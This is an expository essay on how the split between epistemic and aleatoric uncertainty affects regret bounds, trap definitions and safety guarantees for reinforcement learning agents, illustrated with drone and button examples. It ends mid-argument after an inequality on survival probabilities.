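# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in safety guarantees for learning agents

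## The two kinds of uncertainty and what a guarantee says

A learning agent is a program, or a robot running one, that acts, observes the results and uses them to choose its next actions. It can fail because it lacks some fact about the world, such as the thickness of the ice on a pond it is about to cross. Statisticians and engineers call this missing knowledge epistemic uncertainty. An agent can also fail because the world is random, as when a gust of wind tips over a robot on a pavement. They call this randomness aleatoric uncertainty.

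A safety guarantee for a learning agent is a theorem that bounds, under stated assumptions, how much the agent will lose or how likely it is to do harm. Proving one requires a model of the agent's uncertainty, and the same overall probability of an accident can often be modeled either as ignorance or as chance. The guarantee may differ depending on which is used.

### A coin of unknown bias

O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, explains the difference between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty with a biased coin. Someone flips the coin repeatedly to learn $p$, its probability of landing heads. With more flips, their belief about $p$ approaches the true value, but each flip remains just as random.

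Suppose the observer starts out considering all values of $p$ between 0 and 1 equally plausible. After 7 heads in 10 flips, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence) gives an estimate for $p$ of 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.13. After 700 heads in 1,000 flips, the estimate is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.014. The next flip still has about a 30% chance of coming up tails, and even someone who knew $p$ exactly could not predict it any better.

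One can even measure the two parts. Score heads as 1 and tails as 0. The variance of the next flip is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{next flip}) = \mathrm{Var}(p) + \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)],$$

where the first term comes from not knowing $p$ and the second is the average randomness of a flip once $p$ is given. Before any flips the terms are 1/12 and 1/6. After the thousand flips they are about 0.0002 and 0.21, so almost everything that remains is chance. The sum depends on a modelling assumption, namely that the coin has one fixed $p$ and that nothing else about a flip is there to be learned.

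### Where the terms come from

The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) traces "aleatoric" to the Latin *alea*, a dice game. "Epistemic" comes from the Greek word for knowledge. Engineers, who usually write "aleatory", needed the two terms for accidents too rare for their frequency to be estimated by counting. The US Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, for example, built its method for estimating earthquake hazard around treating each kind of uncertainty separately. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* reviewed that method and concluded that much, if not most, of the effort in a study following it would go into handling uncertainty. PNNL, a US government laboratory, describes a general consensus in risk assessment for nuclear plants that aleatory uncertainty represents random variability in the plant and epistemic uncertainty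 represents the analyst's state of knowledge.

The most often cited engineering definition is practical. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. The classification therefore depends on who is modelling and when, and whether it also reflects something in the world is disputed. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) stress in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that the two kinds are mixed in practice. The wind load on a building is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from a limited record, so Li and colleagues regard the model of the randomness as itself epistemically uncertain.

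Machine-learning researchers adopted the terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric" to reason about their models' predictions, but they have not always used them consistently. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) finds incoherence in the field's discussions and attributes it to using two categories to cover more quantities than they can express. For a learning agent, the two kinds of uncertainty can be described more precisely, because the theory of such agents already represents each one.

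### Environments, policies and value

A made-up example will illustrate the definitions. A drone delivers one parcel a day and can fly along the road or the river. It arrives on time on half of all days when it follows the road. Nobody has yet found out how often it arrives on time when it follows the river.

An environment, written $\mu$, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation after any history of actions and observations. For the drone, the observations are "on time" and "late", and the rule includes a 0.5 probability that a flight by road arrives on time, whatever happened on earlier days. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action the agent can take after any history. An example is "Fly by the river until two parcels in a row are late, then use the road for good".

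The reward $r_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that scores day $t$, here 1 for a parcel on time and 0 for a late one. A reward $t$ days ahead has weight $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 days ahead counts 0.37 times as much as the same reward today, and the agent in effect plans over about $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$ days. This horizon grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

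The value of a policy in an environment is the discounted reward one expects it to collect:

$$U(\mu,\pi,\gamma) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

The factor $1-\gamma$, which many texts leave out, makes the weights add up to one, so values lie between 0 and 1 at every horizon. Always flying by road has value 0.5. The best attainable value, $V(\mu,\gamma)$, is the largest $U(\mu,\pi,\gamma)$ that any policy achieves. If the river route in fact works on 90% of days, $V$ is 0.9.

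Most of the theorems concern simpler environments. Suppose the drone's battery is either full or low, and each morning the drone chooses between flying and charging. If the chance of a low battery tomorrow depends only on today's charge and choice, the problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) defines an MDP by its states, an initial state, its actions and the transition probabilities, to which one adds a reward for each state and action. The choice between road and river needs only one state, and learning theorists call such a problem a bandit, after the slot machine.

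### Hypotheses, priors and the mixture environment

So far we have taken the environment as given, but a learning agent has only a set of candidate environments. A hypothesis $h$ is a complete probabilistic description of how the environment responds to the agent's actions, and the map $\rho$ takes each hypothesis to the environment it describes, $\rho(h)$. Suppose the drone has two hypotheses. A river flight arrives on time with probability 0.9 under the good-river hypothesis and 0.3 under the bad-river hypothesis. The road is the same under both.

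The prior $\zeta$ gives each hypothesis a weight before any evidence, say one half each. The posterior is the set of weights after the agent applies Bayes' rule to its observations. One punctual river flight raises the weight of the good-river hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.75, while one late flight instead lowers it from 0.5 to 0.125.

Averaging the environments by their prior weights gives a single random environment, the mixture environment:

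$$\zeta^* = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\zeta}[\rho(h)].$$

The mixture gives the probabilities the agent faces given what it knows. The first river flight is on time with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.6$. The second is on time with probability 0.75 if the first was on time and 0.375 if it was late. The flights are therefore dependent under the mixture, even though they are independent under each hypothesis. The mixture averages over whole histories, and one hypothesis holds throughout each history, so early flights carry information about later ones.

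Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which $h$ is true, and aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains in $\rho(h)` for someone who knows that $h$ is true. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) describes epistemic uncertainty in an MDP as uncertainty about the transition or reward function, and aleatoric uncertainty as the randomness of the transitions and rewards themselves. Some of the control literature calls the two parametric and internal uncertainty, respectively.

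A prior is only one way to express ignorance. Badings and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose mass lies somewhere between 950 and 1,050 kg. The same push on the accelerator will not produce the same speed every time, and transition probabilities describe that variation well. But if nobody has any information about which masses are likelier, Badings and colleagues see no logical justification for assigning probabilities to them. The modeller can then use the set of possible models without weighting them.

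### Regret and learnability

How well can one expect an agent to do when it starts out not knowing which hypothesis is true? The usual yardstick is an imaginary competitor who was told on the first day. The regret of a policy under hypothesis $h$ is its shortfall against that competitor:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,h,\gamma) = V(\rho(h),\gamma) - U(\rho(h),\pi,\gamma).$$

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes regret as the expected reward the agent forfeits "by not following the best informed policy". Bad luck therefore doesn't count as regret. If a drone takes the better route and has an unlucky day, it has no regret for that day, because the best informed policy would have chosen the same route and faced the same odds.

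An agent can seldom reduce its regret to zero because, as *On Practical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observes, it does not know the best action in advance and has to give up some reward to find out. Suppose the drone tries the river for 20 days and stays with it only if at least 13 parcels arrive on time. If the river is bad, the drone makes on average 0.2 fewer on-time deliveries per trial day than it would by the road, or 4 fewer in all. That loss is noticeable when averaged over 100 days but negligible over 10,000.

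A bad river still has about a 0.13% chance of passing the trial, and if it passes, the drone loses 0.2 a day from then on. The drone's average loss therefore never falls below about 0.00026 a day, however long it flies. O'Donoghue notes the same weakness in many algorithms that aim to be "probably approximately correct": they stop learning once they find a nearly optimal policy, and their total regret then keeps growing in proportion to time. The chance of a wrong verdict falls exponentially with the number of trial days, so making the trial grow with the logarithm of the horizon is enough to drive the average loss to zero.

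That is the idea behind learnability. A class of hypotheses is learnable if there is a family of policies $\pi_\gamma$, one for each discount factor, such that

$$\lim_{\gamma\to 1}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi_\gamma,h,\gamma) = 0 \quad\text{for every } h \text{ in the class.}$$

This definition restates the one in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* for rewards instead of losses. Some definitions instead use a fixed number of steps $T$ and require the total undiscounted regret to be sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than $T$. In both cases, the average regret per step must approach zero.

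Both hypotheses about the river pass this test, and so does any class of bandits, but some other classes do not. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) explains that sublinear regret requires the agent to be able to recover from its mistakes, and in fully general environments it may not be able to. A trap is an action that permanently loses a substantial part of the value attainable under a given hypothesis.

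Regret as defined so far is a separate number for each hypothesis. Bayesian regret is the average of those numbers under the prior. Because the value of a fixed policy in the mixture is the average of its values under the hypotheses, the formula shortens to

$$\mathrm{BR}(\pi,\zeta,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\zeta}\big[V(\rho(h),\gamma)\big] - U(\zeta^*,\pi,\gamma).$$

The Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest value in the mixture environment, minimizes Bayesian regret. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) splits any policy's Bayesian regret into the regret of the Bayes-optimal policy and the policy's own shortfall against it. Take the drone with $\gamma = 0$, so that only the first day counts. A competitor who knows whether the river is good averages 0.7, getting 0.9 from the river when it is good and 0.5 from the road when it is bad. The Bayes-optimal choice is the river,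 worth 0.6. A drone that takes the road gets 0.5, so its Bayesian regret is 0.2, of which 0.1 comes from not knowing whether the river is good and 0.1 from choosing the road over the river. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the part due to not knowing goes to zero, because a day's delay in finding out about the river matters less. A prior is learnable when some agent's Bayesian regret goes to zero in this limit.

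*A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bandit Structure in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out that a bound that holds for every hypothesis also holds for the average. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* states that, if the class is countable and the prior gives every hypothesis some weight, Bayesian regret (the average over the prior) goes to zero exactly when regret goes to zero under each hypothesis. At a finite horizon, a bound on the average is much weaker than a bound for every hypothesis. Regret is never negative, so the regret under $h$ is at most the Bayesian regret divided by the prior weight $\zeta(h)$. If that weight is one in a thousand, the regret under $h$ can be a thousand times the average.

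### Why ordinary bounds allow many mistakes

O'Donoghue's regret bound for an algorithm called K-learning is a good example of this kind of theorem. It applies to agents that face an MDP in episodes of $L$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions. After $T$ steps, the algorithm's total Bayesian regret is at most of order $L^{3/2}\sqrt{SAT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The known lower bound for such problems, which rests on somewhat different assumptions, is of order $\sqrt{LSAT}$, and no algorithm can do better than that on every problem. Both bounds grow as $\sqrt{T}$, so there is little room left to improve how regret grows with time.

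The square root of $T$ is what matters for safety, because it lets the number of worst-case mistakes grow without limit even as their rate falls to zero. Suppose the bound is exactly $\sqrt{T}$ and the worst mistake adds 1 to the total it limits. The theorem then allows 100 such mistakes in 10,000 steps, or one in a hundred, and 1,000 in a million steps, or one in a thousand. A drone could crash 1,000 times in a million flights and still satisfy the bound.

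This is deliberate, because an agent that never risks a bad action may never discover a good one. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* explains why the risk is usually worth taking: as $\gamma$ goes to 1, a fixed number of exploratory rounds accounts for a shrinking share of the total value. For the same reason, the bound reflects the severity of a mistake only where the reward records it. If a crash and a late parcel both score 0 for the day, they affect the bound equally. If a crash grounds the drone for a month, it counts as a month of lost deliveries, but a long enough future makes up for that too. In the limit, only a loss that takes a lasting share of the remaining value still affects the bound.

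### The forms a guarantee can take

A user who cares about one particular drone may want something else. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, regret bounds are the most common guarantee in reinforcement learning that holds for each environment separately, while a Bayes-optimal agent does well on average over a large ensemble of possible universes, of which we observe only one. An approach based on worst-case regret needs no prior, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts among its advantages. Theorists also work with guarantees that use a different benchmark or leave reward aside. The main forms are these:

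- A regret bound limits how far the agent falls short of the best policy for the true hypothesis, either under every hypothesis or on average over the prior.
- Bayes-optimality means that the agent attains $V(\zeta^*,\gamma)$, the highest expected value in the mixture environment.
- A worst-case guarantee over a set puts a floor under the agent's value in every model that the designer has not ruled out.
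- A bound on the probability of harm keeps the chance of some named event, such as a crash, below a chosen number.
- A guarantee of matching a mentor ensures that the agent does about as well as a supervisor who shows, when asked, which action they would take.

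## How regret and unrecoverable mistakes depend on what counts as ignorance

Regret compares an agent with a competitor who knows the true hypothesis from the start, so it depends on how much a hypothesis specifies. In the icy pond example, if the ice holds under one hypothesis and breaks under another, the competitor knows whether to cross. If the only hypothesis is that the ice holds with probability 0.9, the competitor knows only the odds, as the agent does. The agent's own chance of getting across is the same in both cases.

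A partition of a prior is a way of writing one overall belief as a weighted set of hypotheses. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, observed that changing the partition can change an agent's regret, and even whether an action counts as a trap, without changing anything the agent could experience.

### The regret that no policy can avoid

No policy has a higher value in the mixture environment than $V(\zeta^*,\gamma)$, so the smallest possible Bayesian regret is

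$$\mathrm{MBR}(\zeta,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\zeta}\big[V(\rho(h),\gamma)\big] - V(\zeta^*,\gamma).$$

Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, call this the minimum Bayesian regret. It does not depend on the agent's algorithm, and they interpret it as the difficulty of not knowing the environment's parameters. Decision theorists would call it the expected value of perfect information, which is the most value an agent should give up to learn the true hypothesis before it starts.

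The partition affects only the average, $\mathbb{E}[V(\rho(h),\gamma)]$. Two modellers whose different hypotheses average to the same mixture environment will agree on $V(\zeta^*,\gamma)$ and on the Bayes-optimal policy, but they may disagree about how well the competitor does. Any such disagreement shifts every policy's Bayesian regret by the same amount, so the modellers will still rank all policies in the same order.

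Merging hypotheses never raises the minimum Bayesian regret. Suppose a modeller replaces two hypotheses with one, averaging their environments in proportion to their weights. Before the merge, a competitor who knew which hypothesis was true could follow a different policy for each. Afterwards, the competitor needs one policy for both, so the competitor's average value falls or stays the same, while the agent's is unchanged. If the modeller merges all the hypotheses into one, the competitor knows no more than the agent, and the minimum regret is zero. In the terms of *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, the value of a fixed policy is linear in the prior, and the best attainable value is convex.

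*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* also gives two readings of a prior over MDPs. The prior can express the agent's subjective belief, or it can be the distribution from which nature actually draws the MDP. In the second case, if the agent knows the distribution, the value it expects from a policy is also the policy's true expected value. The formulas are the same under both readings, so a reader can't tell from them whether a given probability represents ignorance or chance.

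### Two buttons and no way to test them

Suppose an agent must immediately press one of two buttons and can never press again. One button gives a reward of 1 every day from then on, and the other gives 0 every day. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses a similar pair of mirrored environments to show that some hypothesis classes allow no regret bound.

Suppose the modeller uses two equally likely hypotheses, "the left button works" and "the right button works". The competitor always presses the working button and gets 1. The agent gets 1/2 on average whichever button it presses, so every policy has a Bayesian regret of exactly 1/2. This regret is the same for every discount factor, so a longer horizon doesn't help and the prior is not learnable. Pressing at random doesn't help either. If the agent presses the left button with probability $p$, its regret is $1-p$ when the left button works and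 $p$ when the right one does. These add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more.

Now suppose a fair coin inside the panel determines which button works, and the modeller treats the coin as part of the environment. This leaves a single hypothesis, in which each button is worth 1/2. The competitor knows about the coin but not how it lands, so it also gets 1/2 on average. Every policy now has zero regret, and the prior is learnable. It makes no difference whether the coin lands before the agent arrives or when the agent presses a button, since the agent cannot see the coin.

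The regret can also be zero without a coin, when all the uncertainty is ignorance. Suppose the two hypotheses are "both buttons work" and "neither button works", again with equal weights. Either button still gives the agent a 1/2 chance of a good outcome, and because the agent never gets a second press, no experience could distinguish this panel from the others. The competitor gets 1 if both buttons work and 0 if neither does, so its average is 1/2, the same as the agent's, and the regret is zero. Ignorance adds to the minimum Bayesian regret only when knowing the truth would let the competitor choose better.

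### A risky action written three ways

In a slightly richer example, the agent again chooses once and for all, but now has a safe option. Action A gives a reward of 0.8 every day forever. Action B has a 0.9 probability of giving 1 every day forever and a 0.1 probability of ruin, which is a reward of 0 every day forever. In the mixture environment, A is worth 0.8 and B is worth 0.9, so the Bayes-optimal agent takes B.

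Here are three partitions of that same belief:

| Hypotheses and their weights | Competitor's average value | Agent's best value | Minimum Bayesian regret | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "B is safe" (0.9) and "B leads to ruin" (0.1) | 0.98 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| One hypothesis in which B has a 0.1 chance of ruin (1) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B has a 0.2 chance of ruin (0.5) and B has no chance of ruin (0.5) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

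When the hypotheses are "B is safe" and "B leads to ruin", the competitor takes B in the first case and A in the second, and averages $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.98$. With a single hypothesis, the competitor faces the same gamble as the agent. When the hypotheses are that B's chance of ruin is 0.2 or 0, B is a best action under both, because even a 0.2 chance of ruin makes B worth 0.8, the same as A. Knowing which hypothesis is true therefore doesn't help the competitor choose.

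A formula covers every partition of this belief. Let $q$ be the chance that B leads to ruin under a given hypothesis. The competitor gets the larger of 0.8 and $1-q$, and the weighted average of $q$ is always 0.1. The minimum Bayesian regret is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,q-0.2)\big],$$

so only hypotheses with a chance of ruin above 0.2 contribute. For example, a weight of 0.2 on $q = 0.5$ and 0.8 on $q = 0$ gives a regret of $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$.

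The graph for two hypotheses in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* helps explain the table. With the chance of ruin on the horizontal axis and value on the vertical axis, A is a flat line at 0.8 and B is a line that falls from 1 to 0. The agent's best value follows B until the chance of ruin reaches 0.2, where it bends and follows A. The competitor's average lies on a straight line between the points on this curve for the two hypotheses. If the hypotheses put the chance of ruin at 0 and 1, that line passes above the bend, and the gap is 0.08 at a chance of 0.1. If they put it at 0 and 0.2, the line matches the agent's curve and there is no gap.

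An agent that minimizes Bayesian regret takes B under all three partitions, with a 10% chance of ruin in each case. Its regret is still zero under two of them, so zero regret does not show that an agent is safe. A policy that always takes A never risks ruin but has higher regret, at 0.18 under the first partition in the table and 0.1 under the other two.

The designer has to change the reward to make the agent choose A. Suppose the designer thinks ruin is so bad that A deserves 0.95 on a scale from 0 for ruin to 1 for success. The Bayes-optimal agent then takes A under every partition and never risks ruin. With the hypotheses "B is safe" and "B leads to ruin", the agent's regret is 0.045, because the competitor still takes B whenever B is safe.

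The partition between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty matters less when the agent can test an action and then switch to another. With two hypotheses about the river, the delivery drone's minimum Bayesian regret goes to zero as the horizon grows. With one hypothesis, in which chance fixes the river's quality permanently, the minimum regret is zero at every horizon, so the two descriptions agree in the long run. In the button example, the agent can't test an action first, so the two descriptions still give different minimum regrets.

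### A competitor who can foresee chance

Modellers can also keep splitting hypotheses until no chance is left, so that each hypothesis lists in advance the result of every action at every step. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) shows how this affects regret, using an example with two actions. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 at each step. The other gives 1 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin.

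The best agent always takes the action worth 0.8. If the competitor knows only the two averages, it does the same, and the agent has no regret. But one can also describe the coin as an action whose probability of success jumps at random between 0 and 1 at each step. A competitor who knows the current probability takes the coin when it will succeed and the other action when it won't, which averages $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$. Against this competitor, even the best agent has an average regret of 0.1 per step, or $0.1T$ after $T$ steps, and learning cannot reduce it.

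The quantity involved here is called dynamic regret in the literature on changing environments. For the broader families of bandits they study, Liu and colleagues prove that the competitor's advantage approaches

$$T\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \theta_a\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[\theta_a]\Big)$$

as the changes become so frequent that the past no longer helps to predict the next step. Here $\theta_a$ is the average reward of action $a$ at a given step. This is the minimum Bayesian regret of a single step, multiplied by the number of steps. Liu and colleagues consider it a misleading measure, since it makes an optimal agent look bad. They argue that two bandits should count as equivalent if every policy produces the same distribution of histories in both, and they propose a definition of a changing environment that always treats equivalent bandits alike. Regret against a competitor who knows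 the hypothesis fails that test.

A modeller who always treats everything as ignorance still doesn't get a unique value for regret. Suppose a drone flies one of two routes each day, and each route is on time on a random half of all days. A competitor who foresees everything averages 0.5 if both routes are on time on the same days, 0.75 if the routes are independent, and 1 if exactly one is on time each day. The drone averages 0.5 whatever it does, so its regret per day is 0, 0.25 or 0.5. As Liu and colleagues point out, an agent sees only the result of the action it takes, so its experience is the same however the results of different actions depend on each other.

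### Agents whose choices change with the partition

The Bayes-optimal agent acts the same way under every partition, but some other agents don't. *Reinforcement Learning* contrasts it with an agent that minimizes its maximum regret. If this agent considers the two hypotheses "B is safe" and "B leads to ruin", and takes B with probability $p$, its regret is $0.2(1-p)$ under the first and $0.8p$ under the second. It therefore chooses $p = 0.2$, where both equal 0.16. If the modeller instead uses the single hypothesis with a 0.1 chance of ruin, the agent always takes B.

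With the two hypotheses, the agent that minimizes maximum regret has a 2% overall chance of ruin, compared with 10% for the Bayes-optimal agent. But it is not always the more cautious of the two, because it ignores the weights. If the weight of "B leads to ruin" were 0.5, the Bayes-optimal agent would take A, while the agent that minimizes maximum regret would still take B one time in five.

The figure of 0.16 also has a Bayesian interpretation. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (2024) considers the prior under which the minimum Bayesian regret is highest. For "B is safe" and "B leads to ruin", that prior gives ruin a weight of 0.2, which makes A and B equally good, and the minimum Bayesian regret is 0.16. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* proves that this value equals the minimax regret for any finite set of MDPs with finitely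 many states and actions, a known reward and a finite horizon. However, the search for a worst prior changes only the weights on a fixed set of hypotheses.

Partitions matter in practice for agents that learn in simulators. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that train on many levels, such as mazes in which a mouse looks for cheese. An adversary picks levels on which the agent has high regret. If the agent can see which level it is in, a policy whose maximum regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best value on any later mix of those levels.

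This guarantee gets weaker if the agent cannot see the level. If two levels look the same but require different actions, no policy can avoid regret on both. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the unavoidable part irreducible regret. Their bound grows from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + g$, where $g$ is the lowest maximum regret any policy can achieve in training, minus the irreducible regret of the levels the agent meets later.

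Suppose training includes the two-button panel, with each arrangement of the buttons as its own level, and a drone level where the agent can see that one route is on time on 90% of days and the other on 50%. The panel keeps every policy's maximum regret at 0.5 or higher. Taking the worse drone route gives a regret of only 0.4, which doesn't raise the maximum, so the agent has no incentive to take the better one. If the designer instead uses a single panel level where a coin flip sets the arrangement, the panel contributes no regret, and the agent has to take the better route to minimize its maximum regret.

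*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) finds in experiments that agents trained with minimax regret do poorly on many levels when irreducible regret is high. It proposes a stricter objective that keeps the original guarantee and also reduces regret on the remaining levels.

Posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, also depends on the partition. The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current weight and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. In the A/B example, the agent takes B 90% of the time if the hypotheses are "B is safe" and "B leads to ruin", but always takes B if there is only one hypothesis. In the bandit with the coin, Liu and colleagues find that several variants of the method explore too much. When the model assumes that the coin's probability of success jumps at nearly every step, these variants choose the coin about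 half the time or more, even though the other action has a higher average reward and there is almost nothing to learn.

### What makes an action a trap

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, makes the notion of a trap precise for MDPs with finitely many states and actions. Let $V_h(s,\gamma)$ be the best value attainable from state $s$ under hypothesis $h$. The value of taking action $a$ first and acting as well as possible afterwards is

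$$Q_h(s,a,\gamma) = (1-\gamma)\,r(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V_h(s',\gamma)\big],$$

where $r(s)$ is the reward in $s$ and $s'$ is the next state. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, today's reward stops mattering, and $Q_h$ approaches a limit $Q^0_h(s,a)$: the average long-run value of the states that $a$ may lead to. The value-preserving actions are those with the highest limit,

$$\mathcal{A}^0_h(s) = \arg\max_a Q^0_h(s,a),$$

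and every action outside this set is a trap. The long-run loss from taking it is the difference between its $Q^0_h$ and the highest one.

$Q^0_h$ depends on the partition through the hypothesis $h$. Under the hypothesis that the left button works, $Q^0_h$ is 1 for the left button and 0 for the right, so the right button is a trap. With a fair coin inside the panel, there is only one hypothesis, and both buttons have a $Q^0_h$ of 1/2 under it. Neither is a trap because neither is worse than the other, although the panel is just as dangerous as before.

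In the A/B example, B is a trap under "B leads to ruin" because it loses the 0.8 that A would have secured. Under "B is safe", A is a trap because it gives up 0.2 forever. If there is just one hypothesis, which gives B a 0.1 chance of leading to ruin, B preserves value and A loses 0.1. By the strict definition, A is then the only trap, even though it can never lead to ruin. If 0.1 does not count as a substantial loss, there are no traps. Either way, a rule against taking traps would not stop the agent from taking B.

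An unavoidable terrible outcome doesn't make any action a trap. If every action leads to the same dead end, all of them have the same long-run value, so all are in the value-preserving set. That set is never empty, since it always contains the best action.

This is sensible when the dead end comes at the same time whatever the agent does, but the definition also ignores the time before the dead end. Suppose a drone's motor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing for good each day, however the drone flies. In the limit, the long-run value is zero for every action, so even flying into a wall on the first day doesn't count as a trap. A fixed discount factor does account for the loss. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward of 0.9 on each day the motor works, a careful drone has a value of about 0.82, and flying into the wall reduces that to zero.

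At a fixed discount factor, however, being a trap is a matter of degree. If a crash grounds a drone for 30 days, after which it earns as much reward per day as before, the crash loses a share $1-\gamma^{30}$ of the attainable value. The loss is 26% with $\gamma = 0.99$, a horizon of about 100 days, and 3% with $\gamma = 0.999$, a horizon of about 1,000 days. Someone has to decide how large a loss counts as a trap. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the share goes to zero, which fits Kosoy's rough bound on the loss from a nonfatal error: $1-\gamma$ times a number that depends on the MDP and on $\gamma$.

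### Irreversible transitions between states

An unrecoverable mistake can also be defined without a partition, by whether the agent can get back from one state to another. An MDP is communicating if every state can be reached from every other under some policy. The usual measure of how hard this is, the diameter, is the expected number of steps the fastest policy takes from one state to another, for the pair of states where that number is largest. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) notes that the diameter is finite exactly when the MDP is communicating.

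In the A/B example, the agent can never return from ruin to the moment of choice under any of the three partitions in the table. If the agent can see which state it is in, whether it has any chance of returning depends only on the mixture environment, so modellers who disagree about which uncertainty is ignorance and which is chance will still agree on whether the agent can return.

A communicating MDP has no traps, because the agent can undo any move in bounded expected time and the resulting loss vanishes in the limit. An MDP without traps can still have irreversible transitions, since many of these do no harm. Taking A is just as irreversible as taking B.

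A state space can even fail to be communicating because it includes states that never occur. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) gives the example of the video game Breakout, where a wall with a hole in the middle is a valid configuration that no player can reach from a full wall. Including such configurations in the state space makes its diameter infinite. Algorithms that assume the best about states they have not seen keep trying to reach the impossible ones, so their regret grows in proportion to time.

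Fruit and colleagues solve this with an algorithm that gradually stops considering transitions it has never observed. They prove that its regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ without prior knowledge of which states are reachable. But they assume that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. Their result therefore allows for unreachable states, such as impossible configurations of a wall, but not for mistakes the agent can't recover from.

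*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) notes that regret bounds for MDPs typically assume either that the environment is communicating, meaning every state is reachable from every other, or that it resets after each episode. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that the real world is obviously not communicating, since jumping off a cliff is often irreversible. *Learning When Not to Learn* instead studies a bandit model with irreparable costs, where a single action can have infinite expected regret, and its algorithm achieves sublinear regret by being cautious.

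Some regret bounds for agents that learn in episodes avoid the need for resets by having the competitor start each episode from the state the agent has reached. An agent that presses the wrong button in the first episode then has no regret in any later one, because the competitor faces the same dead panel and also gets 0. Kosoy points out that an agent can fall into a trap and still have sublinear regret by this standard. Algorithms that achieve such sublinear regret for sufficiently general classes of environments end up entering every trap they encounter.

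## Repeated exposure to the same hazard

In the examples with the buttons and with actions A and B, the agent took a risk only once. When an agent repeats a risky action, its overall chance of harm also depends on how the risk on one occasion relates to the risk on the next.

Suppose a drone's shortest route passes under a power line, and the operator puts the chance of losing the drone on its first pass at 1%. That figure could come from quite different beliefs:

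- Each pass carries a 1% chance that a gust blows the drone into the line, whatever happened on earlier passes.
- The line's magnetic field either destroys every drone that passes or harms none, and the operator gives a 1% probability to the first possibility.
- Gusts strike independently, but nobody knows how often. The operator's belief about the rate is a Beta(1, 99) distribution, which has a mean of 1%. Someone would hold this belief after starting with all rates equally plausible and then seeing 98 safe passes.

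With gusts at a known rate, the chance of surviving $n$ passes is $0.99^n$. With the doubtful field it is 0.99 however many passes the drone makes, because the first one settles the matter. With gusts at an unknown rate, the estimated risk falls to $1/(100+n)$ after $n$ safe passes, and the chance of surviving $n$ passes is

$$\frac{99}{100}\times\frac{100}{101}\times\cdots\times\frac{98+n}{99+n}=\frac{99}{99+n}.$$

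Some learning objectives multiply per-step survival probabilities, which gives the correct overall probability only if each one is conditioned on survival up to that step.

| Source of the 1% risk | Chance of surviving 100 passes | Chance of surviving 1,000 passes | Estimated risk after 100 safe passes | Chance of then surviving 100 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gusts at a known rate | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 1% | 0.37 |
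| Field that destroys all or none | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
| Gusts at an unknown rate | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.5% | 0.67 |

Jensen's inequality explains the order. If $q$ is the chance of loss per pass, the chance of surviving $n$ passes is $(1-q)^n$, which is a convex function of $q$: it falls steeply at first and then flattens out. The average of a convex function is at least as high as its value at the average, so

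$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-q)^n\big]\ \ge\ \big(1-\mathbb{E}[q]\big)^n.$$

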